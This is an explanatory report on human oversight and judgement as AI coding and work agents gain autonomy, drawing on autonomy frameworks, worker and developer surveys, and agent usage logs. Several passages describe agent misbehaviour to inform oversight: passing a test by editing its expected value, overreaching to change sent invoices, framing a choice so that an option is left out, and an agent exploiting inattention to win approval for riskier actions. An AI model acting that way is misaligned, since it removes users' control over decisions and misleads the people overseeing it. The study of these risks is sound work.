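# Human oversight and human judgement as AI coding and work agents become more autonomous

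## What do autonomy, oversight and judgement mean when an AI agent does the work?

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out over several steps, using tools to run commands, edit files, search the web or fill in forms. Researchers have studied coding agents most closely, though companies now also offer agents for data analysis and office work. Autonomy here means how far an agent's designers and users let it act without a person taking part. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer decisions people make within a piece of work. Some of those decisions are trivial, but the person would have wanted to make others, and it is often hard to tell from the outside whether the person or the agent made them.

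The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and notes that two leading AI companies still stress different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by the language model directing its own steps and use of tools. Taken literally, OpenAI's wording makes independence part of what an agent is, so a system that stops to ask before every step would barely qualify. The looser definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) suits a discussion of oversight better because it leaves open how much an agent does alone. It defines an agent as compound software that includes one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions there.

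### One task, from request to finished change

Suppose an online shop charges 5 percent sales tax. Its software includes an automated test, a short program that runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected value. The test puts three $1.05 items in a basket and checks that the tax is 16 cents, but the code returns 15. A programmer wants the failing test fixed.

With a code-completion tool, the programmer finds the right file, starts typing, and accepts or ignores the next few lines the tool proposes. With a chatbot, the programmer pastes in the error message and some code, reads the reply, and copies whatever looks useful back into the file. Either way, the programmer does the searching, editing and re-testing, and sees every part of the change.

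An agent takes over all that legwork. *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent, uses almost the same request, "fix the failing tests", as an example. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. It uses each result to choose the next step, and can chain together dozens of actions. In the shop, the agent would discover that the code rounds the tax on each item separately. Five percent of $1.05 is 5.25 cents, which rounds to 5, so the tax on three items comes to 15 cents. Rounding once, on the whole basket, turns 15.75 cents into 16. The agent would rewrite the function to round once, run the test again, see it pass, and report that it had finished.

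The agent even decides when to stop. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to running such agents, a task of this sort ends when the model judges that it has completed the work or needs more information. The user then checks the result.

But the agent could also have made the test pass by leaving the code alone and changing the expected value in the test from 16 to 15. Perhaps a colleague introduced item-by-item rounding on purpose last month, so that the tax lines on a printed receipt add up, and forgot to update the test. The shop could defend either rule, and the test cannot show which is right because it passes after either repair. Unlike correcting a misspelled variable name, this decision is a judgement call, meaning that it has more than one defensible answer and no test could settle it.

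Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) divides the decisions in a coding session into planning and execution. Planning decisions set the goal, the general approach and the point at which the work is finished. Execution decisions cover details such as the wording of the code and the choice of files and commands. The division is useful, but it doesn't fit every decision neatly. The choice of rounding rule looks like execution because it is a single line of code, but it also affects what the shop's customers pay.

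### From ten levels to four functions

Engineers were working out how to divide decisions between people and computers long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out a scale of ten levels of automation. At level one a person makes and carries out every decision, and at level ten the computer acts alone and informs the person only if it decides to. The levels in between include ones where the computer lists options, recommends a single option, or carries out its recommendation once a person approves.

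A single ladder cannot show which part of the job the computer has taken over. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the job into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. An agent in the shop could, without help, find the failing test, trace the missing cent to the rounding and write the new code, but still leave the choice of rounding rule to the programmer.

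Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new coordination work. A programmer with an agent spends less time writing code and more time reading the agent's changes, and may eventually lose some of the practice needed to read code well.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role instead of by the machine. The five roles, from the least autonomous agent to the most, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate all five with a research request about the economic impact of generative AI, keeping the model, tools and computer the same. The five roles can also be applied to the shop's failing test.

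As an operator, the programmer runs the job. They open the test, find the tax function and work out what is wrong, while the agent answers questions and suggests lines of code. An agent at this level does not decide matters of preference for the user, so the programmer picks the rounding rule. Feng and colleagues think this arrangement suits high-stakes expert work and people who are learning a skill.

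A collaborator shares the job with the programmer. The agent drafts a plan and the programmer edits it, perhaps keeping the tax question and asking the agent to write extra tests for discounted items. Both can work at the same time, and the programmer can rewrite the agent's code or take over its part at any moment. Who chooses the rounding rule depends on how they divided the work, but the programmer can see and change that division in the shared plan.

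When the programmer acts as a consultant, the agent does most of the planning and nearly all of the work, and asks for knowledge or preferences that only the programmer has. For example, it might ask whether to round tax per item or per basket. The programmer can also pause the agent or request changes, but may be unable to edit the code directly. The programmer still decides how to round the tax if the agent asks, but the agent now decides which questions are worth asking.

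An approver hears from the agent only when it hits a failure it cannot get past, lacks a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. Here the agent picks whole-basket rounding, writes the change, and asks for permission to put it live, and the programmer can accept or reject the finished proposal. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with their example of a research report's format. The agent may ask a user acting as a consultant what the report needs to do, whereas it picks a format itself and asks an approver to confirm it. The user can list in advance which actions require approval, but the agent may never mention tax rules if nobody put them on the list.

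The remaining role is the observer. The agent chooses the rule, changes the code and puts it live. The programmer can only read a log of what it did and press an emergency off-switch, so their only decision is whether the agent keeps running. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make an exception for closed test environments, where mistakes cannot get out, and for work so complex that a person stepping in would add errors.

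Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, have since used the five roles to help companies sort their agents by risk. They rate operator and collaborator as low risk, consultant and approver as medium, and observer as high. These tiers may be a sensible way to grade risk, but they are a poor guide to who decides. In the shop example, the programmer chooses the rounding rule as a consultant, but the agent chooses it when the programmer is an approver, even though both roles are rated medium risk.

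### Why autonomy is a separate choice from capability

All five versions of the story have the same agent. This is the core of Feng and colleagues' argument for treating autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, meaning how well an agent performs. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while a weaker one can run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unattended in the background all day has little agency but a lot of autonomy.

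Claude Code shows the same thing in a commercial product. The user can press a pair of keys to change what the agent may do without asking. In plan mode, it explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. In manual mode, it asks before file edits and commands. A third mode lets it edit files freely but has it ask before most other commands. In auto mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. According to Anthropic, recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode. The company therefore chooses the default level of autonomy.

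Autonomy is not as separate from capability as this claim suggests, though. Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding more help from a user each round until it reaches a fixed success rate. An agent that reaches that rate with no help counts as fully autonomous. On this test, a better model earns a higher level even if the agent's design stays the same, so the result depends on capability as well as design. The claim still holds in a narrower form. Capability limits how much autonomy an agent can use well, and people choose the level within that limit.

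### Oversight, teaming, and who really decides

Human oversight means that a person monitors, checks, corrects or stops what an automated system does. Liu and colleagues distinguish "human-in-the-loop" arrangements, in which a person must take part before each action, from "human-on-the-loop" ones, in which the agent acts and a person can intervene. Claude Code's manual mode puts the programmer in the loop for edits and commands. A programmer who lets the agent run while watching the screen, ready to stop it with a keypress, is on the loop.

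In human-AI teaming, people and agents work towards a shared goal, divide the tasks between them and adjust to one another as they go. The collaborator role is the clearest example. Teaming is different from oversight, and the two can conflict, because oversight needs some distance between the checker and the work. A programmer who wrote half of the tax function with an agent can no longer review it as an outsider.

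Neither term identifies who made a given decision, so it helps to separate the right to decide from actual influence on the decision. Rules, settings and job descriptions define the right to decide. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) divides this right into four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to split it into smaller tasks, to start new ones, and to change the collaboration itself, such as who takes part or which constraints apply. In the metamodel, the amount of authority depends on the task, the context and the agreed way of working. The same agent might therefore edit a prototype freely but need a person's approval before deploying anything in a regulated business.

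A company can set out in advance who has the right to decide, but whether that person has influence depends on what happens during the work. One workable test is whether the outcome would have been different if the person had preferred something else. If the programmer favours item-by-item rounding, but the agent switches the shop to whole-basket rounding and nobody raises the question, the programmer has the right to decide but no influence over the result.

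The programmer can also make the decision before the agent starts work. Claude Code loads a file of project instructions at the start of every session, and the programmer can write in that file that tax always rounds per item. If the agent follows that instruction, it corrects the test without asking anyone.

### Four ways a decision can pass to the agent

When a decision formally belongs to a person but the agent in fact settles it, the agent has displaced that person's judgement. Not every decision that ends up with an agent gets there like this. There are four routes, and the shop's missing cent can travel by any of them:

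- Knowing handover: the programmer tells the agent to use whichever rounding rule it likes, so long as the test passes.
- Unread approval: the agent displays its change to the tax function, and the programmer presses accept without looking.
- Framing: the agent reports that the test is out of date and offers to correct it, and the programmer thinks this over and agrees, never having learned that the code might be at fault.
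- Overreach: the programmer asks for one fixed test, and the agent also recalculates the tax on invoices that the shop has already sent.

When a programmer knowingly hands a decision to an agent, that is ordinary delegation, because they used their own judgement to decide that the agent could make it. But a handover is knowing only to the extent that the person understands which decisions they are giving up. A programmer who types "fix the failing test" without thinking about rounding also hands over the decision about how to round, without noticing. Most requests are a bit like this, since nobody lists every decision in a job before delegating it.

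Unread approval and framing look the same in the project's records, as an accepted change with the programmer's name beside it, but they are different failures. In unread approval, the programmer isn't paying attention, sometimes because of approval fatigue, the fading of attention under repeated requests. In framing, the programmer is paying attention but doesn't see the alternatives. Making the programmer slow down and read would help with unread approval but do little about framing, because they would be reading the agent's account of the choice. The agent doesn't have to say anything false for this to happen, since any summary leaves things out, and here it left out the option that mattered.

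When an agent overreaches, it takes an extra action without approval, so the person may not find out until later. The cause can be mundane. When a long session fills the model's working memory, Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. If an instruction to leave old invoices alone were lost this way, an agent that changed them would be overriding the programmer's decision. More worryingly, approving requests without reading them can also lead to overreach. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit the user's inattention to gradually win approval for riskier actions.

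The harm from overreach depends partly on what the agent changed. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the programmer can restore the old tax function in a few seconds. Those copies do not cover changes to remote systems, so if the shop keeps its invoices in a remote database, rewinding the session will not restore the old figures.

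## Which roles do workers and designers expect AI agents to take?

The shop's programmer would probably be glad to let an agent find the file that calculates sales tax, but less willing to let it decide what customers pay. In studies, people in many other jobs divide their work in roughly the same way. They would hand over much of the labour if they could keep some control over the result, though they differ widely on which tasks to hand over and what counts as control. Designers have their own expectations, and some of their products go further than users want by starting work that nobody requested.

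### A preference for partnership

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. The team took the tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and kept only those done on a computer. Each worker gave a short spoken interview about their job, then rated only tasks they confirmed they knew. Separately, 52 people who research or build AI agents judged how much human involvement each task still needed, given the agents available in early 2025.

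Both groups answered on what Shao and colleagues call the Human Agency Scale. It runs in the opposite direction from most scales of automation, so a higher number means a larger part for the person. One task in the database has a credit analyst study financial statements to judge how risky a loan would be. It could in principle fall at any of the five levels:

- H1: the agent handles the task alone. It reads the statements and produces the risk rating.
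- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best. The analyst might tell it which kind of loan the customer wants.
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. The agent might calculate the ratios while the analyst makes sense of an odd year.
- H4: the agent cannot complete the task without human input. It gets stuck until the analyst explains, say, a large one-off payment.
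- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. The analyst makes the assessment and uses the agent for pieces of it.

Shao and colleagues think levels H1 and H2 suit automation and levels H3 to H5 suit agents that support a person, but they don't consider a higher level better.

Workers most often wanted H3, which was the dominant choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. For 46 percent of tasks, workers' average rating still leaned towards letting an AI system do the whole task, even after the survey had prompted them to think about losing their job and how much they enjoyed the work. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, this leaning towards automation appeared for only 17 percent of tasks, and several people said they would accept help with the workflow but not with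 the content.

"Equal partnership" may overstate what these workers chose. The question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and the middle answer was "Moderate Collaboration Needed". Workers who picked it may have wanted a partner, or may only have expected the agent to make mistakes. Even a real partnership leaves open who decides when the worker and the agent disagree.

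The same distinction between wanting and needing matters when interpreting the survey's best-known result. Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for only 27 percent of tasks. Workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5 percent of tasks, and less for about a quarter. The experts were rating what was technically feasible, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that workers and technologists disagree about the future of work. An editor, for example, can accept that an agent is able to edit a chapter and still want to do it. The experts also agreed with one another only moderately (0.51 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the gap is probably noise.

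Experts rated 16 occupations mostly H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Five of those 16 were among the ten occupations where workers and experts differed most. If agents improve and workers' wishes stay the same, the gap will grow.

### What makes people willing to hand a task over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) extended the question from paid work to everyday life. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had already used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios in nine domains, such as travel, personal finance and professional work, and each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from every domain. The resulting 2,601 ratings let them compare the same person's answers about different tasks, such as booking a flight and coping with distress.

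Respondents wanted an AI system to do a lot or all of the task in 41 percent of ratings, and none of it in 16 percent. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, at 1.51. Workplace tasks averaged 1.96, lower than household management or personal finance.

Wheeler and colleagues then used a statistical model to test which factors predicted these answers when the others were held constant. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor, with each extra point on a five-point scale associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People were also more willing to automate a task if they wanted the AI to take the lead, had used AI for that task before, or expected to save money. Those who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it. Concern about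 privacy, which was high for finance and mental health, did not predict willingness once the model included the other factors.

The result for trust is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents rated their trust and their willingness within minutes of each other. Someone who would let an agent book a flight will naturally say they trust it to do so. More surprisingly, the amount of collaboration people thought a task needed had no independent connection with how much of it they wanted to automate. If involvement and automation were opposite ends of one scale, more of one should have meant less of the other, so apparently a person can want an agent to do most of the work and also want to stay involved.

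Wheeler and colleagues coded 2,156 written descriptions of how people would like the AI to perform a task. In about 66 percent, people wanted the AI to help, suggest or work alongside them. In 48 percent, they wanted it to carry out the task or produce the result itself, and in 26 percent they wanted both. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy, in which the agent does most of the work within set limits and a person still makes specified decisions.

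It is harder to say how many people want the final say. Only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve, choose or override. The question was about how the AI should do the job, not who should have the final say, so people who didn't mention approval weren't necessarily giving it up. Still, the answers are much stronger evidence that people want to be involved than that they want final authority. The respondents were also keener on the technology than most people, with 88 percent describing themselves as at least moderately knowledgeable about AI.

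### Where developers and scientists draw the line

Software developers have given more precise answers, perhaps because they already work with agents. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) studied 448 developers at Microsoft using five levels of autonomy, defined by who decides and who acts. At level 1 the AI has no role, and at level 2 it only suggests. At level 3 it produces the work, but the developer must approve it before it takes effect. At level 4 it decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it, and at level 5 it runs with minimal human involvement.

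In 74 percent of answers, the developer would go no further than level 3, the last level at which human approval is compulsory. Another 10 percent accepted level 4, which keeps an optional veto, and a larger share, 16 percent, accepted level 5, which drops oversight almost entirely.

Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Developers did not choose a level themselves. Three language models classified 1,535 answers by level, and two researchers who recoded a sample agreed closely with the models. About 8 percent of answers fell between two levels, and the team counted each at the lower one. Even if all of these belonged at the higher level, about two-thirds of answers would still be at levels that require the developer's approval.

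The kind of work made a large difference. The typical answer was level 3 for writing code, testing and running infrastructure, and level 2 for design and planning and for the group of tasks that includes mentoring, learning and talking to stakeholders. Developers were happier to delegate testing and security work than coding, partly because testing and security work already includes checking.

Choudhuri and colleagues also distinguished between letting the AI produce the work and letting it decide without approval. Developers who felt highly accountable for a task were less likely to let the AI produce the work. Their willingness to let it decide depended on other factors. It was lower among those who saw the task as part of their professional identity and higher among those who found the task demanding. The last finding is a concern because some demanding work also builds the judgement that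 oversight needs. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that a team under pressure to produce more may hand over that work along with the drudgery.

Individual developers differed widely around these averages. The type of task, the developers' feelings about it and their measured traits together accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in answers. Adding stable differences between individuals raised the figure to 49 percent. A single level of autonomy for all of a company's programmers would therefore suit many of them badly.

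*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about when they want an agent to stop. About 65 percent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user acts as an approver in the first case and a consultant in the second.

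Wu and colleagues first offered the five user roles as answers to a question about autonomy. People who tested the questionnaire found the roles slow and difficult to interpret, so the team replaced them with a plain five-point scale. Developers may have firm views on when an agent should ask them something, even if they don't think of themselves as having a particular role.

Research science is a useful comparison because a passing test rarely settles whether the work is sound. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. Many would happily let agents process large datasets, write code and handle documentation and repetitive administration. But they wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and which files it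 had opened. Even a correct result might be unusable if the agent had read confidential data without permission. Ai2 sorted these concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

Some of the scientists would have a reason to limit their use of AI even if agents improved. One early-career biologist deliberately used it less while learning skills they hoped to teach students later. The interviews covered only 17 people from the institute's existing network, so they can't show how common these views are. They do show that accuracy is only part of what people mean when they say they don't trust an agent.

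### Roles that workers did not choose

Workers' preferences matter less when someone else has already installed the system. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) observed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management using AI systems at their workplaces, and interviewed each for about 90 minutes. The systems included software that flags anomalies in medical scans, automated loan underwriting and shift scheduling. Some may have followed fixed rules, so they are not agents like Claude Code, but such agents could soon fill the same roles.

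In the healthcare cases, the AI was an assistant. Doctors made the decision and were responsible for it, so they wanted help checking the AI's output. One radiologist wished the software would warn when poor scan quality might make its search for a bleed unreliable. Experts wanted brief signals, while trainees needed fuller explanations they could learn from.

In finance, the AI was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and bankers had to explain the outcome to customers. The bankers needed reasons they could pass on and advice about what the customer might change. Some had seen applications fail because of a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, and the software gave them little opportunity to record that context.

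In the management cases, the AI acted as a manager, assigning shifts or making recommendations that everyone expected staff to follow. A recruiting director could still overrule the system, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". This is a clear case of displaced judgement, because the director has the right to decide but using it takes more effort than agreeing. It can happen even when the person is paying attention and the AI stays within its instructions.

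Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations where people must answer for decisions that a machine now makes. The idea is useful, and surveys of preferred autonomy don't measure it. But in this study every healthcare system was an assistant, every finance system an arbiter and every management system a manager. Doctors have more professional standing than chain restaurant crews, so the differences between roles might come from the occupations as much as from the AI's role.

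### What the builders have in mind

In 2025, most developers with working products did not want their agents to be more independent than this. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, concentrating on 86 systems that were in use or on trial, and conducted 20 interview-based case studies. The systems covered 26 fields, of which finance, technology and corporate services were by far the most common.

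In the survey, 68 percent of the deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47 percent for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It can act freely within each stage but cannot change the order of the stages. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran inside a sealed test environment.

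Builders restricted their agents mainly to make them reliable, and less because customers wanted control, so they might lift the limits once the agents improve. Pan and colleagues think human checks may last as a deliberate design principle, and in their case studies people usually made the final judgement on the agent's output. But research prototypes ran for many more steps than deployed products, which suggests that builders try for greater autonomy and reduce it when they deploy agents to real users.

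OpenAI's definition of an agent includes working independently, and several firms now sell "teammates" that join a group chat, follow the conversation and act without being asked. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Google built one, called Team Agent, for its own staff. Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but only researchers who had no part in its design conducted the interviews.

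More than 20 teams used Team Agent over five months. Its designers gave it its own account, so that a team could grant it the same access as a colleague, and told it to be friendly and social. Besides answering requests, it could file a bug report because of something said in a chat, schedule a meeting it inferred people needed, or warn that new work was drifting from earlier design decisions. It could also suggest moving an off-track discussion elsewhere and give people feedback on how they communicated.

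In interviews with 17 users from 11 teams, acceptance of the agent's initiative depended on how users thought it would affect their own control. They felt that the agent should earn its independence gradually instead of using all its abilities from the start. The agent also disrupted teams' work because it handled their unwritten habits poorly. Qadri and colleagues argue that the designers had given a machine the privileges of a teammate without the obligations and tacit knowledge that normally come with them.

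Designers' expectations therefore exceeded users' most clearly on how much initiative an agent would take. Letting an agent do most of a job is different from letting it decide that there is a job to do, and the surveys of workers and developers mainly concern jobs that somebody has already defined. In the written answers that Wheeler and colleagues collected, only 13 percent asked for proactive or continuous help, and much of that was monitoring and reminders. But Team Agent may exaggerate the difference. Its designers included a wide range of behaviour partly to provoke reactions, and they provided restraints, such as a tag that stopped the agent from reading a message. The interviewers sought out both admirers and critics, so their findings can't show what share of users objected.

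A gap like this might not matter if users could decline the extra independence. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026), an economic model of how companies design AI products, assumes they can. The provider sets a ceiling on autonomy, and the user decides whether to use what the product allows. This describes a programmer choosing a mode in Claude Code fairly well, but it fits a workplace less well. An administrator set Team Agent's default access for the whole team, and the loan officers in Lee and colleagues' interviews had no setting to change.

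### Do people act on these preferences?

The preferences people state in surveys may differ from what they do at work. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) reported on 1,250 professionals whom an AI interviewer had questioned for 10 to 15 minutes each about their use of AI. Of these, 65 percent described AI's main role as helping them with tasks, and 35 percent as doing tasks for them. However, when Anthropic analysed conversations with its Claude models, 47 percent were collaborative, and in 49 percent the AI performed the task directly.

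Anthropic considers several explanations for why interviewees described themselves as more involved in the work than its analysis of Claude use suggests. They may overstate their involvement, use different AI products for different tasks, or rework Claude's output after the conversation ends, which the company can't see. They were also not the same people as the users in the analysis. The interview figures count people, while the usage figures count uses of Claude. Someone who spends the morning working through a report with an AI, then asks it for five finished emails, could honestly call it a helper, even though the records would show one collaborative task and five automated ones.

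The 125 creative professionals in the same project provide better evidence. All of them wanted to stay in control of their creative work, yet many admitted that the AI had sometimes made the creative decisions, though Anthropic does not report how many. One artist put the division at 60 percent AI and 40 percent their own ideas. Because the same people described both what they wanted and what happened, a difference between samples cannot explain the gap.

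Wu and colleagues found signs that some preferences reflect experience. Of the developers who had intervened because an agent misunderstood a task, 66 percent wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40 percent of the others. Most respondents were also very concerned about leaked secrets, excessive permissions and unsafe commands. The more worried ones, however, were no more likely to use any of the safeguards in the survey. Because the answers are all self-reported, the survey can only compare what people want with what they say they do. The results still suggest that specific requests, such as a pause before a certain kind of change, deserve more attention than general statements that humans should stay in control.

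How much workers use AI can also be a poor guide to how much they want it. In Shao and colleagues' study, the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26 percent of Claude's use around the start of 2025. Some of those workers may not have known what the tools could do, and others may not have been allowed to use them. Anthropic's interviewees included lawyers, accountants and healthcare workers whose employers did not allow AI at work.

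### What changed between 2025 and 2026

None of these studies put the same questions to the same people in both years, so any account of change has to compare different surveys. The two most comparable are by Shao and colleagues and Wheeler and colleagues, which both told people to suppose that an AI system could do a task completely, then asked how much of it they would want the system to do. In early 2025, the typical task in Shao and colleagues' survey scored about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. In mid-2026, Wheeler and colleagues' workplace scenarios averaged 2.96 when converted to the same scale. The scores may be this close partly by chance, because Shao and colleagues' respondents rated their own daily work, while Wheeler and colleagues' rated a handful of general scenarios. But there is no sign that a year of rapid improvement in agents made people much more willing to hand over whole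 tasks.

In both 2024 and 2025, people resisted giving AI creative work or anything that depends on a personal relationship. They also worried about how colleagues would see them for using AI. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 employees in early 2024, and those in computing and healthcare already expected to lose standing because others would assume that AI did most of their job. In Anthropic's interviews at the end of 2025, 69 percent of the general sample mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work.

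People seem to have become more specific about the conditions under which they would delegate work to AI. In 2025, their main complaint was that AI made mistakes. Distrust of its accuracy or reliability was the leading concern among Shao and colleagues' more negative respondents and the main barrier in 79 percent of Anthropic's interviews with scientists. By late 2026, people were also asking what an agent could access or change and whether they could undo its actions. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents with limits, visible actions or reversible effects. One of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted an agent that cancels subscriptions to show proof that it had done so. The shift may be partly because the later studies asked more directly about safeguards.

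Workers increasingly expect to supervise AI. Anthropic found that 48 percent of its interviewees had considered moving into careers managing and overseeing AI systems. Many of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had already made that change. Although 83 percent said that agents had reduced their workload, 63 percent rated at least half of the survey's ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

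People may become more willing to let agents decide. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy. Wheeler and colleagues found the same for people who had used AI on the specific task, though frequent use of language models in general made no difference. If experience makes people more willing to delegate, acceptance of autonomy should grow as agents spread. But the people most willing to delegate are also the most likely to have tried AI first. Only a survey that follows the same users over time could tell these explanations apart.

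## How much freedom do people give agents in practice?

Surveys record what people say they want from an agent, while coding agents' logs show what people let an agent do, including how long it ran, which permissions the user had switched on, and whether anyone stopped it. But logs can't show whether the user was watching the screen, so it is hard to tell whether people who give an agent more freedom are supervising it differently or just supervising it less.

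### Longer runs at the extreme

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions across Claude Code and agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, the main measure of autonomy was the length of a turn, which is the time from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, so Anthropic doubts that better models are the whole explanation. Regular users may also have come to trust the agent and given it bigger jobs.

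Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is a crude measure of freedom. A faster model finishes the same job sooner and so looks less autonomous. The user base was also changing, with the number of users doubling within weeks while the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides a check from outside Anthropic, using almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is higher than in Anthropic's logs, but this doesn't prove that runs kept getting longer, because these developers are not a sample of Anthropic's users. In both sets of logs, most turns are very short and a few are very long.

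These public logs show a clearer change in who writes the finished code. In 41 percent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the developer committed (saved to the project's permanent history). The share of such sessions rose from under 20 percent in February to over 50 percent in the most recent months. In another quarter of sessions, developers wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent for jobs such as explaining code or finding bugs.

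### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code users can let the agent run without approving any of its actions, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for those with around 10 sessions.

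Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A beginner checks each action before it happens, so there is little reason to stop the agent halfway. An experienced user lets it run and steps in when something looks wrong. If this is right, people are supervising more selectively, and the drop in approvals matters little.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of attention than they seem, though. When an agent asks before every command, a user can refuse a command at the prompt. Without prompts, the user has to interrupt instead, so the interruption rate could rise even if users objected no more often than before. Many interruptions also aren't objections. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing context or correcting the agent in 32 percent of cases. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to carry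 on alone. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether experienced users were paying attention during the 91 percent of turns they did not interrupt.

The comparison is also between different people. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

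Among agents that other companies run on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded a person's involvement when there was none. Some decline is unavoidable, since approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, but it means that people are involved in a smaller share of the steps in the work that is hardest to get right.

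Baumann and colleagues have better evidence that users haven't given up on oversight. Developers pushed back after about 46 percent of their prompts, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. The rate was about the same whether the agent wrote all the code or none of it. But developers who let the agent write everything kept more of its output, 65 percent of lines compared with 56 percent when they shared the coding. Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether that code was better or the developers were less careful. An automated scanner found nearly four times as many new security weaknesses per line in this fully agent-written code as in code that people wrote themselves, so the pushback evidently wasn't catching this kind of fault.

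If agents stopped to ask at the right moments, users could safely watch less. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of the time). But in the public logs, Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only about 3 percent of turns, slightly less often than users interrupted. The two teams studied different users over different months and may have counted questions differently. If the 3 percent figure is representative, agents rarely bring decisions to users, who have to notice them on their own.

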